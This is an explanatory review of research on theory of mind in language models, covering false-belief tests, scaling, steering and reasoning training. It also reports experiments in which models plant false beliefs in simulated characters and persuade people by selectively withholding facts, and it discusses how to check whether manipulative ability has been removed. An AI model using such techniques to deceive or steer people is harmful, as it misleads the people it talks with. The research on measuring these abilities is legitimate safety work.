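The second setting has the same logical structure, with film genres in place of fruit and waiting in place of walking. The character is at a foreign film festival where one film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90. Each lasts two hours, so he can see only one. If GPT-4o had one abstract model of behaviour, its predictions in the two settings should match almost perfectly, but they correlated at only 0.48.

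The researchers then reversed the task and asked GPT-4o to infer mental states from an action. Its inferences about beliefs carried over fairly well between settings (correlation 0.78), but its inferences about desires hardly did (0.18). When it had to infer both together, the correlation was 0.39. Belief attribution, which the Sally and Anne story measures, was therefore the most stable of the abilities they tested.

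The consistency test used Bayes' rule to work out which inferences GPT-4o's own predictions implied. Suppose Jason believes the box holds apples and the basket holds oranges. The model gives him an 80% chance of walking to the basket if he likes only oranges, 10% if he likes only apples and 10% if he likes both. If the three preferences are initially equally likely and Jason walks to the basket, the model should put the probability that he likes only oranges at 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1 + 0.1), or 80%. The test checks only whether the model's predictions and inferences agree, not whether 80% is a sensible figure. GPT-4o's inferences fell short of this standard in both settings. They also fell short of a looser standard, which required only that an inferred mental state lead back to the observed action.

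Muchovej and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o lacks a theory of mind and describe its predictions and inferences as unrelated, but their evidence doesn't support claims this strong. Two sets of answers can be related without agreeing perfectly. The two settings are equivalent for the rule-based models, but waiting an extra 85 minutes for a film is arguably a much bigger sacrifice than walking 50 steps, and a sensible observer might predict differently. When most predictions favour the nearer option, the correlation also depends heavily on the few exceptions and on small differences in confidence. The paper reports no human answers to either set of questions, so we don't know how close to 1 the correlation would be for people.

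### Beliefs that change during a conversation

In the Sally story, a character's belief stays the same while the world changes. But Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez (2026), in *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem*, tested cases in which a character learns something and changes her mind. They had Llama 3 70B write conversations between two characters, with a change of belief planned for a particular turn. In one, Alex wants to book a table for an anniversary dinner and assumes he can book for the same day. Ben, the manager, then tells him the restaurant needs 24 hours' notice.

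Six models answered four-option multiple-choice questions about such conversations. On average they got 63.9% right when asked what a character believed after the change, and 67.5% when asked at which point the belief had changed. They got 27.7% right when asked what the character had believed before the change, which is barely above the 25% expected from guessing and well below their 44.7% on false-belief questions about the same conversations.

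For some models the errors were systematic. Llama 3.1 8B got only 12.1% of the questions about earlier beliefs right, about half the rate of guessing. It must have favored a particular wrong option, most likely the character's current belief. Ullman found the opposite error in GPT-3.5, which kept giving the outdated answer, so no single habit, such as assuming that characters' beliefs are always out of date, explains both errors.

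Nguyen and colleagues compare the pattern to recency bias, people's tendency to give extra weight to whatever they heard last. Because the pattern persists in larger models, they attribute it more to limits in memory and retrieval than to model size. A gap did remain in every model, but the largest Llama model got 40.9% of the earlier beliefs right, compared with 12.1% and 15.6% for the two small ones, so size or later training probably helps.

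The study can't show that the difficulty is specific to minds, because it has no matching questions about facts that changed, such as what time a booking was for before someone moved it. A model that also failed such questions would have a problem with entity tracking, or with memory for text in general. Language models wrote the conversations and checked the questions, and the researchers have not yet tested people on the questions.

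### Matching answers and matching computations

Hu and colleagues distinguish between matching people's answers and matching people's computations, and they think this distinction explains much of the dispute. Most of the positive findings concern answers, while most of the negative ones rely on adversarial examples as evidence that the computation differs. A model can match people's answers while computing them differently, so both sets of findings can be true of the same model.

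They also describe the stronger claim that the model uses the same computation as people and that this computation is a theory of how mental states cause actions. Muchovej and colleagues tested for a theory of that kind, though not necessarily a human one. Psychologists disagree about whether people have such a theory. Hu and colleagues mention that people may instead imagine what they would do in another person's place, or read mental states directly from visible cues. In either case, people might not score perfectly on the consistency test themselves.

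Ullman draws a similar distinction. He argues that we don't have to choose between crediting models with theory of mind and discarding the tests, because people judge minds by more than their output. For example, we think it rude to ignore a person who says "have a nice day", but not a motion detector that plays a recording of it. He would therefore start from a strong presumption that a model has no theory of mind, even if future models also pass the tests with altered stories.

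This presumption guards against reading too much into a high score. But if no set of answers could overturn it, altered stories can't test whether it is true, and the evidence has to come from inside the model. Altered stories can still show how far the behaviour extends, which matters to a developer worried about manipulation, whatever produces the behaviour.

### What brittleness means for removing the ability

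Psychologists distinguish competence, which is having an ability, from performance, which is using it successfully on a given occasion. Failures on altered stories show that these models' performance is unreliable and that they didn't apply a general understanding of belief wherever it was needed. The failures don't show that the ability was absent, because asking the question differently can restore the right answer.

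In Nickel and colleagues' tests on the unaltered stories, Yi 34B got 42.9% right when it answered directly and 100% when it first wrote down the character's belief after each sentence. Vicuna 33B went from 27.3% to 81.8%. The prompt helped by giving the models a method and one worked example of the format, but it did not give them the character's beliefs. Anyone who had tested Yi only with direct questions would have concluded that it couldn't do the task.

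An engineer who claims to have removed theory of mind from a model could make the same mistake. Suppose scores on the Sally story fall from 100% to 50% after the change. The engineer may have removed the ability, or only the model's response to a familiar kind of story. The change might also have acted like Ullman's double space, altering an unstable answer without affecting whatever underlies it. If the model still answers correctly once it writes down who saw what, it still has the ability that worried its developers.

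On a question with two possible answers, a model that has lost all information about a character's belief should score about 50%. A score near zero means that the model still distinguishes the two cases but reliably gives the wrong answer, and a little further training or a different prompt might reverse that. On some altered stories, models score at chance even before the removal. If a model gets only half of the transparent-container questions right to begin with, those questions can't be used to detect a loss, however thorough the removal.

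To show convincingly that theory of mind has been removed from a model, an engineer would therefore need scores from before and after the change, on familiar and altered stories, with and without written steps. The engineer would also need to make the same alterations when testing questions about where objects are. If the model gets worse at those too, the change may only have reduced its reading comprehension.

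## Tests that require acting on another's beliefs

A story test, altered or not, ends with a question about what a character believes or will do. In ordinary life, a person who wants to help or mislead a colleague isn't given that question. They have to notice that the colleague's belief matters, work out what it is, and choose an action based on it. A model could answer questions about beliefs correctly and still not use those beliefs when it has to act.

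Zhou, Madaan and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Are Large Language Models from Agents with Theory-of-Mind?*, measured this gap early on. They changed the final question in stories from ToMi, the set on which GPT-3 had done little better than chance. In one story, Owen leaves while a suit is in the cupboard, and Nathan then moves it to a basket. ToMi asks where Owen will look for the suit. Zhou and colleagues added that both men plan to use the suit soon, and asked the model which of them it would most like to help by telling him where the suit is. The right choice is Owen, because Nathan moved the suit himself. Twenty people checked about 80 of the new items, and at least 17 of the 20 agreed on each item.

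GPT-4 answered 93% of the original questions correctly but chose the right person to help only 50% of the time. Guessing would score 26%. The larger of two PaLM 2 models fell from 87% to 30%. If GPT-4's two scores cover the same stories, it must have given the right belief but the wrong action in at least 43% of them. In Owen's story, that would mean predicting that he will look in the cupboard but then choosing to help Nathan, as if Owen already knew about the basket.

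When the researchers added the sentence "Owen will look for the suit in the cupboard" to the story, scores rose steeply, although GPT-4 could usually work that out itself. So its main difficulty seems to have been realising which belief mattered. Its score also rose from 50% to 71% when the researchers prompted it to predict what problems the characters might face and then pick the action that would help, even though the prompt didn't state what any character believed.

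Wagner, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Theory*, divide theory of mind into two steps: deciding whether, and how deeply, to model another mind, and then drawing the right inference. They argue that most tests skip the first step, because a question such as "Where does Sally think the marble is?" already makes it clear that the model should consider Sally's beliefs. They also asked models how many levels of belief each question in two difficult benchmarks required. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at this, so the hard part of those benchmarks was the logic.

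Riemer and colleagues argued in a 2024 position paper that theory-of-mind benchmarks are broken for language models. They distinguished literal theory of mind, which is tracking or predicting what others think and do, from functional theory of mind, which is using those inferences to make sensible decisions. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) takes up this distinction.

### Choosing the same word

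Rocca and colleagues tested functional theory of mind with a game in which two copies of a model must pick the same word from a list without communicating. One copy plays a tailor and the other a surgeon, and the words are "fabric", "scalpel", "stitches" and "bicycle". The instructions always state who knows what. If each knows the other's job, the best choice is "stitches", which suits both. If only the tailor knows the other's job, both should pick "scalpel", because the surgeon has no reason to think of tailoring. If neither knows, both should pick "bicycle", which has nothing to do with either job.

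The researchers ran 10 such scenarios on 14 models, for 1,260 games in all. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the expected word nearly every time when at least one player knew the other's job. When only one player knew, most of the other models chose the expected word in 20 to 30% of games, compared with about 6% for two players both choosing a given word at random. When neither knew, almost every model failed unless prompted to think about what the other player knew, and even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled.

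Many failures came from mistakes about who knew what, but in many other games the models tracked both players' knowledge correctly and still failed to coordinate. Players also tended to favour their own point of view. In one transcript, a model playing a carpenter acknowledges that it has to match an unknown player, then picks "sawdust" because the word is closely tied to its own trade.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead needs some caution because the model also generated the scenarios and judged the written reasoning. Its word associations may match the expected answers simply because it generated the scenarios. Rocca and colleagues have not yet tested people on the game, and they might not choose "bicycle" either.

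### Finding out what someone wants

In the word game, a player learns everything it needs to know about the other player from the instructions. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) uses a task in which the player may have to discover this information. A persuader tries to get a target to choose proposal A over B and C. Each proposal affects three things, such as the safety of AI systems, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The target likes some of these effects and dislikes others, but doesn't know four of the nine effects. The persuader knows all nine and can withhold facts but not lie.

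The target is a computer program that answers questions truthfully, accepts what it is told and volunteers nothing. With no new facts, it keeps its initial preference, say C. If it learns all the facts, it chooses B. It chooses A only if the persuader reveals the right two facts and withholds those that favour B. The persuader can see the target's information and preferences in the revealed condition, but has to ask about them in the hidden condition.

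The researchers compared 124 people with several models, chiefly OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview. In the revealed condition, o1-preview succeeded in 78% of games and people in 22%. In the hidden condition, people succeeded in 29% of games, 11 points more than o1-preview, whose success rate was not significantly above the 10% that the researchers had set as chance.

The model failed largely because it didn't ask what the target knew and wanted. On its first turn it revealed 2.3 facts on average, while people revealed 0.5. People asked about everything the target knew and wanted in about 40% of games, and no model did so in more than 23%. A hint that questions might help made no difference to o1-preview's success. But when the researchers made it choose between asking and revealing on every turn, it won 80% of games, compared with about 20% in the ordinary version. The 80% figure comes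 from only 20 games, but it suggests that the model could use the answers well once it had them.

Moore and colleagues have only thin evidence for their conclusion that people have a causal model of other minds and language models lack one. People did no better when they could see the target's wishes, which suggests that many found the game confusing. The researchers also suspect that some didn't fully understand the instructions. A model that acts before gathering information might also do so when no minds are involved, for example when diagnosing a fault in a machine.

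### Bringing about a belief

In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026), models had to give characters specified beliefs without any conversation, by moving people and objects between rooms. For example, Olivia should end up in the cafeteria believing that the laptop is in the break room, when it is really in reception. A model could do this by putting Olivia and the laptop in the break room, sending Olivia to the cafeteria and then moving the laptop to reception. Other goals involved one character's belief about another's belief, or combined up to three such aims.

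Six models attempted 600 tasks, and 40 people attempted 15 each. For every task, the researchers also wrote a story in which the goal had already come about and asked the models who believed what. To pass this question version, a model had to answer every question correctly. The table covers the 440 tasks that involved a false belief.

| | Passed the question version | Brought about the beliefs |
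|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.8% | 79.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.7% | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80.9% | 36.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.1% | 33.6% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 10.0% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.3% | 0.0% |
| People | not tested | 54.8% |

A very low question score predicted failure at the action version, but among the four stronger models the question score was not a useful predictor. Their question scores were within eight points of one another, while their action scores ranged from 34% to 80%, in the reverse order. For GPT-5, the link was also weak across individual tasks. It brought about the beliefs in 82% of the tasks whose questions it had answered correctly, and in 73% of those where it had got at least one question wrong.

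GPT-5's lead over people is hard to interpret. The human participants had all passed two practice tasks, and they used a drag-and-drop screen because people had done unexpectedly badly with text in a pilot. The invented world is also very simple. Characters go wherever the model sends them and believe only what they have seen, so a player can succeed by tracking who was in which room, which would not be enough to mislead a real colleague.

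Every model did better at producing true beliefs than false ones. Slater and colleagues call this a positive signal for alignment, since it suggests models may be worse at deceptive tasks than at honest ones. But the human group showed the same difference, and it was much smaller for GPT-5, the most capable model they tested.

### Persuasion without a model of the listener

Persuasion seems to require theory of mind, because an argument that convinces one listener may not convince another. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*. They repeated the proposal game with OpenAI's later reasoning model o3, then replaced the program with human targets. In one version, the targets acted on values that the researchers had assigned to them, and in the other they acted on their own values. The table shows how often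 the persuader won.

| Target | o3, hidden | People, hidden | o3, revealed | People, revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 6% | 29% | 65% | 22% |
| Person with assigned values | 51% | 34% | 66% | 35% |
| Person with their own values | 43% | 37% | 94% | 54% |

In the hidden condition, o3 did no better than chance against the program, but it did at least as well against people as human persuaders did. Its leads over the human persuaders were not statistically significant. The samples are small, and the 94% comes from 18 games.

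With targets who had assigned values, o3 asked only 0.4 questions per hidden game but revealed 4.4 facts, while human persuaders revealed 1.9. The researchers worked out what the program would have chosen after hearing those facts, to see whether they alone would have been enough. It would have picked the persuader's proposal in 2% of games, both for o3 and for human persuaders, so people too were persuading one another without finding exactly the right facts.

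Some of this difference comes from how the researchers built the program. When two proposals looked equally good, it stuck with its first choice, whereas a person might go along with the persuader. People also volunteered what they wanted, so o3 could have learned something about them without asking. The experiment therefore shows that o3 could persuade people without the careful questioning that the program required, but not that it ignored what they wanted or believed. o3 also didn't win by confusing people, since those with assigned values never chose a proposal that was worse for them than the one the program would have chosen.

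Moore and colleagues suggest that o3 may succeed by presenting a large amount of information or by retrieving familiar arguments on the topic. If so, a model could be very persuasive because it has many relevant things to say, even if it tailors few of them to the listener.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) makes a harder comparison, testing an AI against 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm whose median experience was about 10,000 conversations. The canvassers shifted people's attitudes by 6.9 percentage points, and the AI shifted them by 5.9 points more. A large supply of arguments may have made up for a weak grasp of the listener, but the result would fit equally well if the AI understood its listeners better than the canvassers did. In a related experiment on charitable giving, participants rated their conversation partner on seven possible reasons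 for donating, including emotion, anticipated regret and information about the issue, but none of these ratings measures whether the AI correctly judged what the listener believed.

### What a lower story score would leave in place

Developers who want an assistant that is poor at manipulating people can't rely on story scores to check for this. A model trained until it fails the Sally story may persuade people as well as before if its persuasiveness comes mainly from many facts and arguments. It might also still be able to plan what others see. GPT-5 answered at least one question wrongly on 102 of the false-belief tasks, yet it brought about the required beliefs in 74 of them.

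Conversely, developers might make a model much worse at steering people without much change in its story scores, since Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 84% of the question versions but only a third of the action versions. None of these researchers removed anything from a model, so their results show only that a model can do well on one kind of test and poorly on the other, not what a particular intervention would do.

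A model that does badly when it has to act may also need little help to do well. Requiring o1-preview to choose between asking and revealing raised its performance from about 20% to 80%, and anyone building a product around a model could add a similar step. Developers would therefore need to test persuasion directly on human listeners, and repeat the test with software that makes the model ask what its listener knows and wants.

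## How scores vary with model size, training stage and language skill

Kosinski could not separate the effects of model size and release date in his sample. This is easier with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because most of their developers report each model's size and how much text it was trained on. A few also release checkpoints, copies of a model saved at intervals during training.

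Three studies from 2026 gave open-weight models the same 192 short passages, which Sean Trott and others had written for an earlier test of GPT-3. In one scenario, Ed puts his keys in the hall and Seana moves them to the study. Ed either watches her or misses the move. The passage breaks off after "Ed thinks the keys are in the" or "Ed goes to get the keys from the", and the researchers compare the probabilities a model gives to "hall" and "study" as the next word. Each of the 12 scenarios has 16 versions, which also vary the order in which the two places are mentioned. Half of the passages are true-belief controls, so a model that always names the old place scores 50%.

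### Size and accuracy in 41 models

Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, tested 41 models from five families. They counted a model as sensitive to a character's knowledge if its probabilities shifted reliably towards an object's new location when the character had seen it moved. After correcting for multiple comparisons, they found that 14 of the 41 models (34%) met this standard.

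The standard is low, because a model's probabilities can shift in the right direction and still favour the wrong place. On average, the models favoured the right place in 56.4% of passages. The best models, versions of the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2, did so in 74.5%. Of the 613 people in the earlier study, who each completed one passage, 82.7% answered correctly.

Size was the only feature of a model that significantly predicted its accuracy. A model with ten times as many parameters scored about 8 percentage points higher. The amount of training text and instruction tuning made no significant difference once the researchers had accounted for size. Together, the three features explained 44% of the variation in accuracy. If the size trend continued, models would have to be more than a thousand times as large for their average score to reach the human level.

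Accuracy may not keep rising with model size. The researchers also tested seven larger models, most with 70 billion parameters or more. All seven were sensitive to what the character knew, but their accuracy ranged from 57.8% to 73.4%, and none beat the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2. The wording of the task doesn't explain the low scores. When the researchers rephrased the passages as questions for 21 instruction-tuned models, average accuracy rose only from 59.4% to 62%, and the best models did not improve.

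The effect of size is also less certain than the regression statistics indicate, because the regression treated the 41 models as independent, although models from the same family tended to give similar answers.

Trott and colleagues also asked how much of the human pattern of answers could come from exposure to language, since these models learn only from text. People named the old place more often for some passages than for others, and the best model's probabilities accounted for 26% of that variation. Larger models generally accounted for more. But for every model, the researchers predicted people's answers better when they also considered whether the character had seen the move. So people were responding to the character's knowledge in a way that none of the models fully captured, even though the models were trained on far more text than anyone reads in a lifetime. A better model trained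 on the same text might still close some of the gap.

### The effect of the word "thinks"

Both people and models named the old place more often after "Ed thinks the keys are in the" than after "Ed goes to get the keys from the". The effect in people was in the middle of the models' range, unlike the effect of what Ed had seen. Trott and colleagues suggest that "thinks" hints at a mistake. A speaker who knows that Bo went to the store would normally say that Alex *knows* it, so saying that Alex *thinks* it leaves room for doubt. A model could learn this from how often "thinks" appears near false or uncertain claims. This explanation would also fit Ullman's altered stories, where "believes" and "thinks" seemed to prompt the standard answer.

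In *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) gave the 192 passages to 17 models with between 270 million and 70 billion parameters, and allowed for differences between model families. Each additional billion parameters raised the odds of a right answer by about 5%. But the improvement came from the false-belief passages, and larger models did worse on the true-belief ones. The researchers conclude that increasing size does not always improve performance.

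A model may score lower on true-belief questions because it has become less sensitive to what Ed saw, or only because it has become more inclined to name the old place. Their figures for four sizes of OLMo 2 at the end of main pretraining (the long first stage, in which a model learns only to predict text) help to distinguish these explanations. The table converts their accuracy scores into how often each model favoured the old place.

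| Wording and what Ed saw | 1 billion | 7 billion | 13 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ed thinks", missed the move | 29% | 56% | 94% | 98% |
| "Ed thinks", saw the move | 25% | 31% | 81% | 65% |
| "Ed goes to get", missed the move | 25% | 4% | 54% | 83% |
| "Ed goes to get", saw the move | 23% | 0% | 10% | 25% |

The old place is the correct answer only if Ed missed the move. The gap between how often a model names the old place when he missed the move and when he saw it therefore measures how much its answer depends on his knowledge. After "goes to get", the gap grows with the size of the OLMo 2 model, from 2 points to 4, 44 and 58. After "thinks", it is 4, 25, 13 and 33 points across the same sizes, because the larger models often name the old place even when Ed watched the keys move. Larger versions are therefore more sensitive to Ed's knowledge, at least after "goes to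 get", but also more likely to answer as if "thinks" signals an error. The human accuracy of 82.7% corresponds to a gap of about 65 points.

Averaged over all four rows, accuracy rises from 52% to 57%, 64% and 73%, with the 32-billion-parameter model scoring highest. Trott and colleagues ranked the 13-billion-parameter model higher on the same passages. This may be because they tested finished models and calculated the probability of a word slightly differently, but the disagreement is still a reason not to rely much on the ranking of any two models.

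Kouwenhoven and colleagues then tested whether the wording itself causes the answers, using a 7-billion-parameter instruction-tuned OLMo 2. They recorded the difference between its activations on matched passages with "thinks" and "goes to get". They then steered the model by adding this difference to its activations, or subtracting it, while the model processed a new scenario. Adding it to "goes to get" passages raised accuracy when the character had a false belief and lowered it when the belief was true. Subtracting it had the opposite effects.

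An engineer could therefore lower a model's false-belief score by weakening its response to one verb, without making the model any worse at working out what Ed had seen. Only the true-belief controls would reveal this. The researchers did not check whether steering also changed the model's answers to factual questions about the stories.

### What a model learns first

Researchers can test checkpoints from a single model to see whether belief sensitivity appears before or after other abilities. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) followed three sizes of OLMo 2 and four of Pythia, an older family, through pretraining. The Pythia models were trained on about 300 billion tokens and the OLMo 2 models on 4 to 5 trillion.

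Accuracy rose above chance only in models that were both large and extensively trained. Pythia stayed at chance even with 12 billion parameters, and so did the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, despite training on 4 trillion tokens. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2 improved, but only late in pretraining. These results qualify the finding that the amount of training text made no significant difference across 41 models, since more text may help only larger models. Pythia and OLMo 2 also differ in design and in the content of their training text, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the number of tokens.

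OLMo 2 had good grammar long before it showed any sensitivity to beliefs. Kouwenhoven and colleagues tracked its grammar on BLiMP, a test of sentence pairs in which the model should assign the grammatical sentence a higher probability. The 7-billion-parameter model passed 80% within its first 25 billion tokens, but needed at least 300 billion to stay above chance on the belief passages. Its grammar score then stayed steady, while its score on the belief passages fluctuated. Elsewhere, the paper gives the two points as 0.05% and 12.5% of training and calls the second 25 times as long, although those percentages differ by a factor of 250.

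Entity tracking offers a closer comparison, because the belief questions also require it. Rivière and colleagues added four entity-tracking questions to each passage, two about where the object was at the start and end of the story and two about who had put it in each place. They focused on the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2, which had shown the clearest belief sensitivity.

This model's answers about the object's location and about who had moved it generally improved earlier than its answers about beliefs, and reached a higher level. But it never learned to identify who had first placed the object. Throughout pretraining it favoured the character who moved the object later, even when the researchers reworded the questions.

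The model also made mistakes about what the person who moved an object believed. In one passage, David leaves a bottle of wine in the garage and Marta moves it to the fridge. Marta always knows where it is, but after "Marta thinks the wine is in the", the model tended to favour "garage". It made this kind of mistake more often when David had missed the move, as if his false belief had carried over to her. GPT-3.5 made a similar mistake about Mark in Ullman's cat story.

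The model therefore became sensitive to beliefs after it could track places, but before it could track every aspect of a situation. We would expect this order if belief reasoning builds on entity tracking, but also if the questions about places were simply easier and neither skill depended on the other. The model's failure to say who first stored the wine is puzzling, because a reader would normally use that fact to work out what David believes. The model may have lacked the information, or it may have had a strong tendency to name the character who acted last, but it is hard to tell from one model and one set of stories.

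### Training after the base model

Van Duijn and colleagues found that only large instruction-tuned models matched children in their tests. They suggested that instruction tuning rewards a model for taking the user's point of view into account, much as cooperation rewards people for considering one another's. Newer comparisons give this idea modest support. Trott and colleagues found no significant benefit from instruction tuning across their 41 models, but Kouwenhoven and colleagues estimated that it raised the odds of a right answer by about 40%, and that reasoning training roughly doubled them. The reasoning estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range from a 10% increase to a fourfold one.

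Instruction tuning helped most on false-belief passages that ended with "goes to get", where base models were weakest. Rivière and colleagues saw the same improvement in the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2, but the 32-billion-parameter version did worse on true-belief passages after the same kind of training. Reasoning models did better on false-belief passages that contained "thinks" and worse on other types, so their higher average may reflect an even stronger response to that word.

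This was not a fair test of reasoning models, though. Kouwenhoven and colleagues compared next-word probabilities, so these models could not write out the intermediate steps they had learned to use.

### Theory of mind and pragmatics

The 192 passages all follow one plot. For a broader comparison, Tsvilodub and colleagues averaged each of their 48 models' scores over 22 sets of theory of mind questions and 16 sets of pragmatics questions, which covered irony, metaphor, indirect answers and similar cases. The two averages have a correlation of 0.68, with an uncertainty range of roughly 0.49 to 0.81. The range is wider in practice because many of the models are closely related.

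Some of this correlation must come from language skill, since a model that misreads the question will fail both kinds of test. The researchers therefore predicted each model's pragmatics score from its size, whether it had received further training after the base stage, and either its theory of mind score or its average score on two language tests, BLiMP and SNLI. SNLI tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Using the theory of mind score predicted results left out of the calculation significantly better than using the language score.

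This is good evidence that grammar and simple inference don't explain the whole connection, but weaker evidence that theory of mind itself does. OLMo 2 passed 80% on BLiMP very early in training, so finished models' scores on such a test may be too similar to predict much. An average over 22 sets of questions is also likely to be steadier than an average over two. The theory of mind questions include some about faux pas, and the pragmatics questions include some about deceit, so the two groups overlap in content.

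The researchers also found no reliable difference between the models' accuracy on the two groups of questions after controlling for features such as model size. They treat this as evidence for shared mechanisms, but two tests can be equally hard without drawing on the same ability. Their estimate was too imprecise to rule out a sizeable difference. They acknowledge that both kinds of test probably also draw on more general abilities. In the other half of the study, they tested for shared components more directly by switching off parts of the models.

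### How general capability could produce the correlation

The correlation could arise simply because some models are better than others at nearly everything. Statisticians call general capability a confounder in such a case, and they can estimate what remains without it by calculating a partial correlation:

partial correlation = (*a* − *bc*) / √((1 − *b*²)(1 − *c*²))

Here *a* is the correlation between theory of mind and pragmatics, *b* between theory of mind and general capability, and *c* between pragmatics and general capability. The product *bc* is the correlation that general capability would produce by itself. The denominator adjusts for the variation in each score that general capability does not explain.

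Tsvilodub and colleagues measured *a* as 0.68 but did not measure *b* or *c*. The values in the first column below are invented for illustration, and *b* and *c* are assumed to be equal in every row.

| Assumed correlation of each score with general capability | Partial correlation between theory of mind and pragmatics |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.62 |
| 0.6 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 |

At 0.8, the result is (0.68 − 0.64) / 0.36, or about 0.11, which is too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of 48 models. At 0.6, it is (0.68 − 0.36) / 0.64, or 0.50, which would still be substantial. The published correlation is therefore compatible with either a strong specific link between the two abilities or almost none.

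High values are plausible, because language models' scores on most tests rise together. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.82 between eight widely used benchmarks, and finds that a single factor accounts for 90% of the variation in 19 models' scores on five tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming and science. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews earlier work on other samples, which found lower average correlations of 0.56 and 0.73.

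Model size is related to this general factor but is a poor proxy for it. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) found that models with more parameters had more general ability, with diminishing returns, and concluded that other characteristics must also matter. Controlling for size, as Tsvilodub and colleagues did, therefore removes only some of the confounding by general ability.

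Theory of mind and pragmatics scores can't both follow a general factor as closely as those five benchmarks do. If each correlated with the factor at 0.95, which is roughly what a 90% share of the variance implies, they would correlate with each other at more than 0.8. The observed correlation is 0.68, and the difference could come from measurement error or a separate ability affecting at least one of the scores.

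### Mathematics and research skill

None of these studies reports how theory of mind correlates with skill in mathematics or research in current models, which is the correlation that matters most for an AI research assistant. The false-belief comparisons cover only open-weight models with at most 72 billion parameters. Trott and colleagues left out the strongest closed models because their developers disclose too little about them.

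The closest comparison is *Academically intelligent LLMs are not necessarily socially intelligent* (2024), which tested 13 models on social intelligence and five academic abilities. The social scores correlated significantly less with the academic scores than the academic scores did with one another. This suggests that social skill is partly separate from academic ability, but a noisier social test would produce the same pattern. Social intelligence is also broader than false-belief reasoning, and the models are now old.

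*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) suggests a closer connection. It estimated separate abilities for models from three families. Knowledge depended mostly on size, while reasoning models were better at both quantitative and logical reasoning and at modeling other minds. Reasoning and modeling other minds therefore improve with the same kind of training, but this does not show how closely they correlate across models.

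To measure the missing correlation between belief tracking and other abilities, researchers would need to test many current models on belief stories with true-belief controls, and separately on mathematics, research skill and general capability. Even if the correlation were high, a single model that excelled at mathematics but could not track beliefs under any wording or prompt would show that a model can have the first skill without the second. Partway through its training, OLMo 2 had good grammar but scored at chance on belief tests, though nobody has shown that a model at that stage could do useful research.

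## Whether training for reasoning improves the scores

A correlation across models can't show whether better reasoning improves theory of mind, because the models differ in many other ways. A more direct test is to improve a model's reasoning and see whether its belief scores also rise. Developers have in effect run this test by building reasoning models. They use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem repeatedly and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The problems are typically in mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers. If theory of mind is tightly coupled to general reasoning, this training should raise belief scores too.

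Researchers can roughly estimate the effect of reasoning training by comparing a reasoning model such as DeepSeek-R1 with a non-reasoning model from the same family, such as DeepSeek-V3. They can also test a model such as Claude or Qwen3 with written reasoning switched on and off. The parameters are identical in both conditions, so this comparison shows only the effect of writing out the steps.

### Steadier answers to altered stories

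*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* compares Claude with thinking on and off, alongside GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3 mini. The standard tests were too easy to show much difference. Claude got full marks on the Sally and Anne stories in both modes. On questions about nested beliefs and remembered facts, it scored 100% with thinking and 92% without.

The difference was larger on seven new stories based on Ullman's alterations, each with two questions. Claude averaged 71% with thinking and 50% without. The whole gap comes from six questions on which Claude without thinking earned half marks. The researchers gave half marks for a nearly correct explanation or for changing an answer when asked why. In one of these stories, Jake puts toys in a shoe box and labels it "nike shoes" himself. Without thinking, Claude first answered that Jake believes the box holds shoes, but when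 asked why, it switched to toys because Jake had just put them there. Both modes scored zero when the container was transparent or when the object was on a container instead of in it.

The paper therefore interprets the gain as steadier use of an existing ability rather than a new form of social reasoning. The half marks fit this reading well, though the researchers say 14 questions are too few to measure the size of the effect. They suggest testing this interpretation by giving a base model several attempts at each question. If it succeeds with probability *p* each time, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model that is right 30% of the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. If the reasoning model only finds the same answers more reliably, its lead should disappear under this measure. The questions would need many possible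 answers, because with two options even ten blind guesses would almost always include the right one.

The paper also reproduces results from Kim and colleagues (2025), including scores on a reworded version of ToMi. These show why the true-belief controls still matter for reasoning models. The "effort" setting controls how much a model reasons before answering.

| Model | False belief | True belief | Average |
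|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (not a reasoning model) | 38.5% | 80.5% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.0% | 59.5% | 68.3% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 90.5% | 38.5% | 64.5% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% |
| o1, low effort | 98.5% | 37.0% | 67.8% |
| o1, high effort | 97.0% | 49.0% | 73.0% |

With more reasoning effort, o3-mini went from 62.5% to nearly perfect on false-belief stories, but its average didn't change. It had become more likely to treat characters as mistaken, without getting better at telling which ones were. o1 did improve with effort, but its gain came from the true-belief stories. The false-belief scores alone would therefore show a large benefit for o3-mini and none for o1.

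### Mixed results on larger benchmarks

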